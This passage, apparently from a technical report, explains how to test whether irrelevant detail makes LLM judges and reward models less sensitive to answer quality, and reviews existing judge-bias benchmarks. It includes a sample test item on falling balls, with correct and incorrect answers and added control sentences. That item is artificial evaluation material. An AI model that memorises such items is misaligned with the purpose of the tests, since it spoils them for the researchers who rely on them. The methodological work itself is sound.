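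The dilution index avoids both problems, because subtracting one reward from the other cancels the zero point and dividing one spread by the other cancels the unit. If rewards of 3.1 and 0.7 become 2.5 and 1.3, the spread falls from 2.4 to 1.2 and the index is 0.5. A reward model that gives rewards ten times as large has the same index, although its spread falls by 12 points instead of 1.2. Testers should compare reward models by this index, never by points lost.

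The average shift in scores is harder to interpret. If the detail is in the answers, the tester can divide the shift by the spread of scores without the detail, so the result doesn't depend on the reward model's units. If the detail is in the user's question, the prompt has changed, and the zero point of the scores may have changed with it. The shift then doesn't show whether the reward model favors the detail.

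### Random noise and falls in accuracy

Suppose a good answer scores two points higher than a bad answer on average, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is independent and normally distributed, the good answer scores higher in 92% of runs. Dilution that halves the gap between the average scores reduces this to 76%. An irrelevant detail that leaves the gap at two points but doubles each score's standard deviation also reduces it to 76%. A fall in accuracy therefore isn't enough to show dilution, even when irrelevant detail clearly caused the fall.

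Scoring each version many times distinguishes dilution from noise, because dilution shifts the average score, while noise widens the spread without moving the average. The individual scores also show whether the judge's score moved slightly toward the middle in every run or the judge ignored the evidence in some runs, like the people who reset their estimates to 50%.

Yagubyan had two OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's usual verdict on the pair. A majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict. These pairs were unusually hard, since both answers typically scored above 9 out of 10. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers, so some of the disagreement may reflect position bias.

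Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely output each time, reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can bias the result. A temperature of zero would be especially unhelpful for measuring dilution, because a judge that prefers the good answer with 95% probability and one that prefers it with 55% probability would both choose it every time.

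Several published measures can't separate dilution from noise or bias. The Bias Sensitivity Rate of Zhou and colleagues is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when an irrelevant feature is present. It doesn't count wrong verdicts that become correct. If a judge is right in 85% of runs on every pair, asking it again will produce a rate of 15%. Zhou and colleagues trained one judge to resist bias. Its accuracy was higher with the features present (77.4%) than without them (72.1%), but its Bias Sensitivity Rate was still 10.8%.

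Li and colleagues measure the average size of the change in scores, regardless of direction. If a good answer goes from 8 to 7 and a bad one from 3 to 4, the average change is one point. It is also one point if both scores rise by one, which would be a directional bias.

### Reluctance to give extreme scores

Some judges avoid the ends of a scale even when the input contains nothing irrelevant. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), Zhang, Elluri and colleagues had language models score clock drawings, a common screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Most of its errors were this small, so it was within one point of the correct score 92% of the time, and that overall figure doesn't show that it avoided the ends of the scale.

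The crossed design separates dilution from a judge's general tendency to compress scores. If a judge halves the distance between every pair of answers, a spread of 6 becomes 3 both with and without the detail, so the index is 0. In statistical terms, dilution is an interaction, meaning that the effect of quality on the score depends on whether the detail is present. With more than two levels of quality, the tester can fit a line through the judge's scores against the correct ones, as Zhang and colleagues did, and then use the slope instead of the spread in the formula for the index.

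A judge might also become more cautious whenever it has more to read. Tetlock and Boettger found that people who read supporting evidence made more extreme predictions, which counts against this explanation for people. The equivalent test for a judge is to lengthen the good answer with sound, relevant reasoning and the bad answer with more of its faulty reasoning. If the spread between their scores still shrinks, the shrinkage seen with irrelevant text is probably not due to its irrelevance.

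### Longer input

Adding detail makes an answer longer, and length alone could reduce accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by at least 7.9% when 30,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) separated the evidence from the question, even though a mask prevented the models from attending to the extra tokens.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that masking text can itself lower accuracy. The models had to find a four-digit code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When Liu hid the same text behind a mask, accuracy fell to about half. When Liu replaced the neutral text with statements that resembled the evidence, some of which gave a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% across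 the longer texts.

A tester should therefore add a third condition, with neutral text of the same length and in the same place as the irrelevant detail. If both shrink the spread equally, length is enough to explain the effect, but if the detail shrinks it more, the content matters. The neutral text should be ordinary prose, because blank space can reduce accuracy much more. In one of Liu's tests on multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text reduced accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space reduced it to 36.0%. Liu's models were small and were not judging answers, so a tester can't assume that neutral text is harmless to a judge.

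*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a useful control for judges that check an answer against a source. The control replaces the true source with one from another question, matched for task and length. With the substituted source, the judge flagged more text as wrong, and some of the extra flags happened to land on real errors. A tester who counted only the errors caught could have mistaken this for better judgment.

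### Averages and confidence intervals

Calculating the index separately for each question and then averaging gives unstable results. If one question's spread falls from 5 to 3 and another's rises from 0.2 to 0.5, their indices are 0.4 and −1.5. The average of −0.55 would suggest that the detail made the judge much more discriminating. Averaging the spreads first gives 2.6 without the detail and 1.75 with it, for an index of 0.33.

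The confidence interval should reflect the choice of questions as well as the variation between runs. One method is the bootstrap, in which the tester draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculates the index. The tester does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each question drawn must keep all of its versions and repeated scores. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way because repeated answers to one question are not independent. Miller shows that on a reading test where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one.

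Keeping each question's scores together also makes the test more sensitive, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares two models on 164 coding problems. The smallest difference an ordinary comparison could detect was about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

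Extra runs can reduce the variance only so far. In one of Miller's examples, where answers are either right or wrong, scoring each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the overall average, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions.

Choosing questions by their scores creates a false dilution effect. If the tester keeps only the questions on which the judge gave a wide spread of scores, some will have qualified by luck. Their spread will shrink in the next run even if the tester adds no detail, so the original scores can't serve as the baseline. The tester should either choose questions without looking at the judge's scores or rescore the versions without added detail and use the new scores as the baseline.

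*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Kaplan's Calibrated Instrument, with safeguards that would suit a dilution test. One is to compare two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A dilution test could do this by scoring the versions without detail twice and checking that the index is close to 0. Another is to include a change with a known effect, such as an instruction to keep all scores near the middle, to confirm that the test can detect a smaller spread.

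The remaining safeguard is to decide in advance how small an effect must be to be unimportant. Suppose the tester chooses an index of 0.1. An interval from −0.04 to 0.07 would then be good evidence that the judge has no important dilution. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 would not, although it also includes zero.

All of these intervals describe one judge with one prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when calculated without accounting for the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. Adding questions makes this worse, because the interval narrows around a result that might change with a different prompt. A claim about language model judges in general requires repeating the test with several judges and prompts.

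## Building test items

A test item is one question with a good and a bad answer, each in several versions that differ only in what the tester has added. To build one, the tester chooses the criterion, decides how the answers will differ, writes an irrelevant detail, checks it, places it and adds control texts. The criterion comes first because a detail can be irrelevant to one criterion but relevant to another.

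### Fixing the criterion

Suppose a correct answer to a physics question ends with a paragraph about croquet. The paragraph makes the answer longer and less focused, so a judge that grades overall quality should take off points, and this can look like dilution. If adding the paragraph lowers the correct answer's score from 9 to 7 and a wrong answer's score only from 2 to 1, the lowest score available, the spread shrinks from 7 to 6. The dilution index is then 0.14, even though the judge may have given the physics its full weight.

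The simplest precaution is to name the criterion, for example by asking the judge to rate only the correctness of the conclusion and the explanation. The tester should not also warn the judge to ignore irrelevant material, because the warning might reduce dilution and so would change what the test measures.

The crossed design adds the same detail to both answers, which cancels a padding penalty that is equal for both. It doesn't cancel unequal penalties like the one above, so the original scores should be well away from the ends of the scale.

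The tester can also put the detail in the context, such as the user's question or a case description, so that neither answer contains padding. Zhou and colleagues did this to test whether judges follow the majority. They inserted a statement that most people preferred the worse answer and left both answers unchanged.

Test items for a reward model need more care, because the tester can't give the model a criterion and the people whose preferences it learned may reasonably dislike padding. If only the good answer contains the detail, the change in spread will partly reflect that dislike. The tester should therefore put matching detail in both answers or in the user's question.

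### Choosing the difference between the answers

The two answers should differ in one respect that decides the criterion, and be alike in length, tone and layout. Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of real answers and, for most biases, excluded pairs in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long as the preferred one. That limit is too loose for a dilution test, because a 40-word detail makes up 44% of the result when added to a 50-word answer, but only 29% when added to a 100-word answer.

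Scores also need room to move in both directions. If the good answer always gets 10 and the bad one always gets 1, any change will narrow the gap, even one caused by random noise. The good answer should therefore have a small flaw, and the bad answer some merit.

### Irrelevance by rating and by construction

A tester can show that a detail is irrelevant by asking people to rate its relevance, as with Robert's tennis, or by building a task in which the right answer follows from known rules, as with the mixed pairs of beads.

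In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) applied the second method to medical text by writing short cases based on 15 clinical scoring systems. One of these, CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

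An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the patient is at high risk whatever the missing information is. The sentence "Family history included maternal osteoarthritis" adds no points, so it doesn't change the risk level. A program can compute the right answer for every case.

Watanabe and colleagues asked language models which of two cases contained enough information for a decision. A tester could adapt these cases for a judge by writing one answer that adds up the points correctly and one that doesn't. The original prompts named the scoring system without listing its rules, but a dilution test should include the rules. Otherwise, a judge might count osteoarthritis as a risk factor because it doesn't know them.

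Even with exact rules, a sentence meant to be irrelevant can indirectly reveal a scored item. For example, mentioning an antidiabetic drug reveals that the patient has diabetes, which scores a point. A physician therefore checked every irrelevant sentence for direct or indirect references to scored items.

Rules can also conflict with common sense. In the theft story that Albertazzi and colleagues used, one irrelevant clue was that a witness had seen a suspicious van near a crime scene. This would be a lead in a real investigation, and was irrelevant only because of the probabilities stated in the instructions. Those probabilities also gave the same weight to every clue that named a suspect, whether the suspect had taken out a loan or loitered outside the victims' houses. A judge would need these probabilities in its prompt, and might still weigh the clues by their ordinary meaning.

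Test items based on balls or scoring rules give the clearest evidence that a judge has made a mistake. But few of the answers that judges usually grade fit these formats, so a test on essays or advice has to rely on ratings.

### Writing the detail

An irrelevant detail should be true and should be about something in the question, as Robert's tennis is about Robert. If an answer says a ball is green when the question gives no color, a judge can reasonably penalize it for inventing a fact. Details added to an answer should therefore be general truths, and invented facts about the case should go in the question. Numbers, technical terms and citations are poor choices in either place because judges may reward them for their own sake.

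Adding a detail to a plain answer is safer than removing one from a detailed answer. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rewrote answers to add or remove a feature, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated the quality of the rewrites from 1 to 10. Simple rewriting averaged 9.38 for adding a feature and 7.97 for removing one.

It is safer still to paste in the same sentence and leave the rest of the answer alone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that language models make other changes even when told to change only one thing. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it nearly always corrected typos too. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original sentiment, and compares the two rewrites. Both have their typos corrected, so the effect of the corrections cancels out.

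The proof that this works assumes that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the reward regardless of the rest of the answer. That assumption may not hold in a dilution test, which is meant to detect additions whose effect depends on the quality of the answer.

A test also needs many details, since an effect might depend on one odd sentence. Watanabe and colleagues wrote one irrelevant text for each scoring system at each of three lengths, or 45 in all. With only one text per system at each length, the effect of the text is hard to separate from that of the system. A tester can avoid this by writing a pool of details for each question and drawing from it at random.

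One study's method of varying length is worth copying. The study used three texts, averaging 8, 43 and 127 tokens, and each longer text contained the shorter one. If a longer text has a greater effect, the extra sentences must be responsible.

### Checking that the detail is irrelevant

Tetlock and Boettger checked their details with three groups of people. They began with 50 details for the grades task and 54 for the child abuse task. Forty-five students judged each detail on its own as a sign of a high value, a sign of a low value, or useless. A detail counted as irrelevant only if at least 80% of them rated it useless.

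Details that are useless separately can be informative together. Living 40 miles from campus might not suggest anything about a student's grades, and neither might not having a car, but together they suggest that the student misses lectures. Tetlock and Boettger therefore showed all the chosen details to 15 other people and asked whether the person described was likely to be above or below average. The details still seemed uninformative as a set.

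The third check was for details that suggest an average case. Another 40 people rated 25 pieces of information for each task and could now mark a piece as a sign of an average value. More than 80% still rated each chosen detail as useless. More than half of them used the new option for 15 of the 50 pieces, so they weren't avoiding it.

A tester can repeat all three checks with people who won't see the main test. The number of raters matters as much as the 80% threshold. A detail that only 60% of people would consider useless has about a 17% chance of passing with 10 raters, but less than a 1% chance with 45.

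The judge should go through the same checks, in separate conversations so that the questions don't alert it to the purpose of the main test:

- **Each detail alone.** The tester shows the judge the question and the detail, without an answer, and asks whether the detail makes a particular conclusion more likely, less likely or neither.
- **All the details together.** If an item uses several details, the tester asks the same question about the whole set.
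- **A sign of an average answer.** The tester asks whether the detail suggests that the rest of the answer is good, bad, average or none of these. A score from 1 to 10 wouldn't work here, because a judge might give a 5 either to mean "average" or because it has no idea.

The tester should repeat each question with different wording and a different order of options. Forty-five runs of one judge are less informative than 45 raters, because they all come from the same model.

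If people rate a detail irrelevant but the judge doesn't, the tester should keep the item and report it separately. A smaller spread on that item might only mean that the judge wrongly treated the detail as evidence. The best evidence of dilution would come from details that the judge had rated irrelevant.

A reward model can't answer these questions, so the tester has to rely on human raters. The tester can also do a rough check by scoring a noncommittal answer, such as "I'm not sure", with and without the detail. A difference in score would suggest a directional bias.

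Testers should not choose details by their effect on scores. Albertazzi and colleagues needed an irrelevant clue for the introduction to their story. They paid people to pick the clue they thought had left earlier participants closest to 50%, and used the most popular choice. They chose it over the clue that had actually produced the most balanced beliefs, because that clue might have done so by chance.

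Zhou and colleagues applied a final filter to most of their pairs that would cause a similar problem in a dilution test. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the answers in each altered pair, and kept the pair only if the model's choice still matched the original human preference. For the bias toward specific details, 362 of 500 pairs remained. In a dilution test, this filter would remove the items on which the detail led Gemini to the wrong choice, and probably many that would mislead similar judges.

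### Placing the detail

The detail should go at the beginning or end of an answer, because a sentence in the middle makes the reasoning harder to follow, which is a real fault. Putting the detail at the beginning in half of the items and at the end in the other half would show whether the position matters.

In a pairwise comparison, the same irrelevant sentence in both answers may look strange. The tester can instead use two different sentences that have both passed the checks, and swap them between the answers in half of the runs.

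Putting the irrelevant detail in the question is closer to the human experiments, where the irrelevant facts were part of the case. But the detail shouldn't call for a response. If a user mentions being nervous about an exam, a kind answer might include some reassurance, and the remark would then be relevant to the answer's quality. A judge might also show dilution with one placement but not the other, so the results for each should be reported separately.

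A tester who presents evidence in stages can also vary how much of it comes before the uninformative detail. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the facts of medical cases one at a time. They inserted text with no new information about 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and also at the point where the evidence first became sufficient for a diagnosis.

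### Varying vividness

The paper *beyond the obvious* describes vivid information as concrete, emotional and likely to bring images to mind, and cites findings that it carries disproportionate weight in people's judgments. However, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, report that vividness often has no effect on people's attitudes and can make them either more or less favorable.

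Each test item needs a plain and a vivid version of the same irrelevant detail. If a tester compares the vivid version only with no detail, any effect could come from the detail's vividness, irrelevance or length. The two versions should state the same basic facts in the same number of sentences and appear in the same place. They should also have the same number of tokens, counted with the judge's own tokenizer, because models divide text differently.

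Separate raters should confirm that one version is more vivid, and both versions should pass the irrelevance checks. Items should avoid violent material, since a judge might treat it as a safety problem. If a language model writes the vivid version, it should also write the plain one, so that any stylistic habits appear in both.

### Adding control texts

Control texts help to show why a detail changed the spread. They should match its length and position.

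Plain filler is the neutral text that controls for length. It should be unrelated to the question, but this can make it look out of place in an answer, which may affect the judge's rating.

Repeated evidence can serve as a control because it adds length without changing the subject. To compare it with irrelevant text, Feng and colleagues repeated an earlier medical fact in one copy of a conversation and added a sentence such as "The weather is sunny today" at the same point in another. In a test of judges, each answer would repeat part of its own reasoning. This control isn't perfectly neutral, because repetition can emphasize the good answer's sound reasoning and the bad answer's mistake.

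The last control is an explicit statement that there is no further information, like the messages Albertazzi and colleagues used in one version of their story. It is most useful when a judge scores an answer, receives the addition and then scores the answer again. Any change after the statement shows how much the judge revises its scores merely because someone asked twice.

### A complete item

This example uses a question about falling objects: "A steel ball and a wooden ball of equal size start falling together from the same height in a vacuum chamber. Which one lands first?"

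The judge rates the correctness of the answer's conclusion and explanation from 1 to 10. A reward model receives only the question and the answer.

- **Correct answer:** "The two balls land at the same time. Gravity pulls harder on the steel ball, but the steel ball has more mass to accelerate, so the accelerations are equal."
- **Incorrect answer:** "The steel ball lands before the wooden ball. Gravity pulls harder on the steel ball, and nothing in a vacuum offsets the extra pull, so its acceleration is greater."

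Both answers have 29 words, and each addition in the table has 21. A real test would also need to match the token counts. The tester adds the same type of sentence to the end of both answers.

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Plain irrelevant detail | "Steel balls are common in many kinds of wheel bearing, and wooden balls are common in garden games such as croquet." |
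| Vivid irrelevant detail | "Steel balls shriek inside the worn wheel bearings of old bicycles, and wooden balls crack like gunshots across sunlit croquet lawns." |
| Plain filler | "Public libraries lend books to their members, and many of them also keep newspapers, maps and recordings for visitors to use." |
| Repeated evidence, correct answer | "Gravity pulls harder on the steel ball, but the steel ball has more mass to accelerate, so the accelerations are equal." |
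| Repeated evidence, incorrect answer | "Gravity pulls harder on the steel ball, and nothing in a vacuum offsets the extra pull, so its acceleration is greater." |
| No further information | "There is no further information about the two balls, the chamber, the height of the drop or the floor beneath them." |

To test the other placement, the tester leaves both answers unchanged and puts the added sentence in the question, just before "Which one lands first?" The repeated evidence is then the question's first sentence, which also has 21 words.

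A strong judge will probably give the correct answer a 10 and the incorrect one a score near the bottom of the scale, leaving little room for either score to become more extreme. It can help to add a third answer that reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason: "The two balls land at the same time. Gravity pulls equally hard on the steel ball and the wooden ball, so neither ball can accelerate more than the other." In fact, gravity pulls harder on the steel ball because it has more mass.

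This answer also has 29 words and should score between the other two. Each answer has 11 versions (the original, plus five types of addition in each of two places), so the complete item has 33.

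## What existing judge benchmarks measure

Published benchmarks for judge bias use far fewer versions of each answer than the example with the falling balls. Most start with two answers, one known to be better, then change something that shouldn't matter and count how often the judge's verdict changes. These benchmarks have found many features that sway judges, but most change only one of the two answers, so they can't show whether a feature makes the judge less sensitive to quality.

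### JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in March 2026, is the broadest of these benchmarks and covers 12 types of bias. Seven concern the surface of an answer: its length, citations, formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and concreteness. Two concern the text around the answers: a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, and a phrase such as "let me think about it" between the answers, which makes the second look like a correction of the first. The other three are the order of the answers, statements about the author's gender, and statements about the author's race.

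For each type, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs of answers from a public collection with human preference labels. To test a surface feature, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then filtered the pairs, leaving between 291 and 397 for each surface feature.

The table gives the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. The reward models' overall figures leave out the three types that depend on order or surrounding text.

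| Judge | Kind | Length | Authority | Concreteness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 11.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted | 13.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 12.4 |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 30.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompted | 66.0 | 28.2 | 45.5 | 35.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | Trained to judge | 73.8 | 42.4 | 75.1 | 38.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Trained to judge | 51.2 | 62.5 | 68.6 | 42.4 |
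| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 15.5 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 22.2 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 31.8 | 11.7 | 38.2 | 26.6 |

The best reward models did about as well as the best prompted judges. Small models trained specifically to judge did much worse, perhaps because training taught them to rely on superficial features. Random variation accounts for part of each prompted judge's figure. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

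### Concreteness bias

Concreteness bias is a preference for answers with specific details, such as exact figures and technical terms. Of the 12 types, it comes closest to a test of irrelevant details. In the benchmark's example, the question is whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, and the concrete answer wrongly states that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90.

Such details rarely reversed correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Kimi K2, but they reversed three-quarters of Auto-J's. For the seven reward models in the study, the share of correct verdicts reversed ranged from 7.8% to 38.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that large general-purpose models have enough knowledge to identify the details as misleading.

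Adding details to a good answer should raise its score if the judge has a concreteness bias, but lower it if the judge is prone to dilution. JudgeBiasBench doesn't test either prediction, because it removes details from the good answers.

The details in these items are also relevant to whether an answer can be trusted. Even an unbiased judge should react to an exact figure, trusting the answer more if the figure is right and less if it is wrong.

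In one respect, the gender and race items are closer to irrelevant detail, since they only add a statement such as "I am a woman" to the better answer. This reversed 15% to 55% of the reward models' correct verdicts, compared with 10% to 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to discriminatory associations, which may well be right. But dilution would also lower a good answer's rating if the answer contained an irrelevant personal fact, and so would a bias against odd openings.

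*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) includes a control in its test of identity bias. Some notes describe an answer's author as, for example, a refugee or a woman, while the control note describes the author as a software engineer. If the control note has the same effect as the others, prejudice against a group does not explain the effect.

### Why one-sided items are ambiguous

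Suppose a judge scores a good answer 8 and a bad answer 4. The table shows what happens if an irrelevant detail adds a point to the score of any answer that contains it, or if it moves that score a point toward the middle.

| Where the detail appears | Directional bias: good, bad | Dilution: good, bad |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Only the bad answer | 8, 5 | 8, 5 |
| Only the good answer | 9, 4 | 7, 4 |
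| Both answers | 9, 5 | 7, 5 |

If a benchmark adds the detail only to the bad answer, the good answer scores 8 and the bad answer scores 5 under both directional bias and dilution. To distinguish the two effects, the benchmark would also have to score the good answer with the detail added, which gets 9 under directional bias and 7 under dilution.

Recording only the winner loses more information, because the good answer wins in every row. Halving the difference between two scores doesn't reverse their order, so dilution shows up in a benchmark that counts reversed verdicts only if the answers were already close or the scores vary between runs.

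One-sided items can also reward a judge for the opposite bias. If only bad answers contain citations, a judge that penalizes every citation will do very well. Zhou and colleagues trained two reward models on data in which worse answers carried the features being tested. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the original pairs to 80.5% on the altered pairs for one model, and from 77.2% to 83.7% for the other. With ordinary training, the same models' accuracy fell by about 20 points. The specially trained models had probably learned, at least in part, to treat the features as signs of a bad answer.

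A newer benchmark has the same problem. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added fabricated citations to 500 incorrect answers and none to the correct ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Google's Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%. There is no baseline without citations, so the errors include any that the judge would have made anyway. When the prompt warned about this bias, Claude's accuracy rose to 90.6%. Claude could have reached that accuracy by ignoring the citations or by counting them against an answer.

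### Length and citations

The measured size of a bias depends heavily on the answers in the test. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a benchmark that also covers 12 biases. For its length test, GPT-4-Turbo padded the worse of two answers to each of 500 mathematics and science questions. The six judges, all from 2024 or earlier, kept their verdicts in 88% to 98% of cases, so length mattered much less than it did for most judges in JudgeBiasBench.

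The likely reason is that the better answers in CALM's length test were clearly better. Ye and colleagues give this explanation for a similar contrast within CALM, where biases were stronger on ordinary preference data than on factual questions. Lukassen and colleagues also found that most of their tests mainly reversed the judge's low-confidence verdicts. A high percentage may therefore mean that a judge is easily swayed or that the test contains many close pairs.

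*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured length bias on 50 pairs of answers that didn't differ in quality. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Extra length can therefore help or hurt an answer, depending on the judge. But because the paired answers didn't differ in quality, the test can't show whether length makes a judge less sensitive to quality differences.

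The results on fake citations come closer to dilution. CALM's examples put the citation in the worse answer. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 21% of these comparisons, compared with 7.5% when it judged unaltered pairs a second time. Ye and colleagues observed judges openly favoring answers because of their citations. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, by contrast, GPT-4o scored single answers from 1 to 10, and an incorrect or irrelevant reference lowered the average score for good answers from 9.12 to 3.94.

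If citations raise the scores of bad answers and lower the scores of good ones, the spread of scores shrinks. But these two results come from different questions and prompts, and a false reference is a fault that a judge should penalize. The size of the fall is also puzzling, because an altered answer entered the dataset only if GPT-4o gave it a score of at least 9.

### The distraction tests

Two older benchmarks test whether plainly irrelevant information affects a judge. The earlier one, CoBBLEr, comes from *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The judge compares answers from two anonymous systems, with a sentence such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples" added to its instructions. The added sentence resembles the detail about Robert's tennis in the student experiment.

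Koo and colleagues counted how often the judge chose the system mentioned in the sentence. The judge saw each pair in both orders, so random choice would give about 25%. Human raters chose the mentioned system 35% of the time, Vicuna 78%, InstructGPT 54%, ChatGPT 6% and GPT-4 0%.

A low figure counts as a good result on this test, but zero is suspicious, because a judge that ignored the sentence would still choose the mentioned system whenever its answer was better. GPT-4 may have counted the sentence against the answer. Either way, the test measures whether the sentence pushes the judge toward or away from the mentioned system, not whether it makes the judge less sensitive to quality.

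CALM improved on this by using 439 pairs with a known better answer and adding a note about the author, such as "Assistant A loves eating pasta," to each answer in turn. GPT-4o kept its verdict 74.9% of the time when the note was about the better answer's author and 83.0% when it was about the worse one's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, at 90.4% and 85.1%. When the models judged the unaltered pairs twice, GPT-4o gave the same verdict 92.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 91.5%.

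These figures suggest that GPT-4o counted the note against an answer and Claude counted it in the answer's favor. They don't establish this, because they also include verdicts that changed from wrong to right.

All of these judges are now old. Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests in October 2026 and added three of their own. They tested seven prompted judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. They also corrected a flaw in CALM's data, which always showed the better answer first and so made judges that favor the first answer look accurate.

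The main measure is the share of verdicts that change when the note is present, minus the share that change when the judge sees the same prompt again. A judge counts as biased only if the difference is reliably above 5 percentage points. By this standard, every typed decision model was biased in three to eight of the 12 tests. Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The prompted judges from 2026 were less biased.

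This rerun could provide evidence about dilution without any new test items. If a note raised the judge's rating of the answer it was about, the judge would choose the good answer more often when the note was about that answer and less often when it was about the other one. If a note instead moved the rating of its answer toward the middle, the judge would choose the good answer less often in both placements. For example, if the judge chooses the good answer 90% of the time without a note, and notes on both answers would halve the log odds, a note on either answer alone would lower the rate to about 84%. The distraction test has both placements, so an analyst could check which pattern occurs, using repeated runs or reported probabilities to rule out noise.

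The analyst would have to keep the two placements separate, because pooling them can hide dilution. Lukassen and colleagues also report a pooled figure, the average change in the probability of the answer that the note mentions. In the dilution example, this probability falls from 90% to 84% when the note mentions the good answer and rises from 10% to 16% when it mentions the bad one. The average change is therefore zero, as if the note had no effect.

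CoBBLEr and CALM put the irrelevant fact in the instructions, while *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* puts it in the answer. Its dataset has 50 questions, each with one good answer and 11 altered versions of it, including one with irrelevant details. Almost every kind of alteration lowered the average score. A full dilution test would also add irrelevant details to bad answers and check whether their scores rise.

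The other half of the test would need bad answers, which the dataset already has. One of the 11 versions contains a factual error, and GPT-5.1 gave it an average score of 3.38, compared with 9.20 for the original. Adding the same irrelevant details to the version with the error would complete the test.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their study because a note about "Assistant A" is meaningless when a reward model scores one answer at a time. Benchmarks for reward models have to change the answers or the question instead of adding such a note.

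EvalBiasBench, from *OffsetBias* (2024), is an early benchmark for both reward models and prompted judges. It tests for six types of bias, including length and concreteness, and measures how often a judge chooses the better answer. On concreteness, GPT-4o was right 92.9% of the time, GPT-3.5 60.7% and PandaLM, a small model trained to judge, 14.3%. Each figure comes from only 28 judgments, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from about 77% to 98%. JudgeBiasBench, which has far more pairs and includes a comparison with the original answers, has largely replaced EvalBiasBench.

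*RM-Bench* (2024) tests how style affects a reward model's ability to pick the correct answer. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The hardest comparisons are between a concise correct answer and a detailed incorrect one. Among nearly 40 reward models, even the best available at the time had difficulty beating random guessing when style favored the wrong answer.

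The benchmark is still in use. Zhou and colleagues' reward models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, agreed with its labels 67% to 71% of the time. The same models scored 87% to 91% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

RM-Bench already has a crossed design because both answers appear in every style. A tester could calculate a dilution index for style by comparing the spread between the two concise answers with the spread between the two detailed ones. A smaller spread between the detailed answers would show that detail makes correctness count for less. This is close to dilution but not the same, because the added text explains the answer more fully and is therefore relevant.

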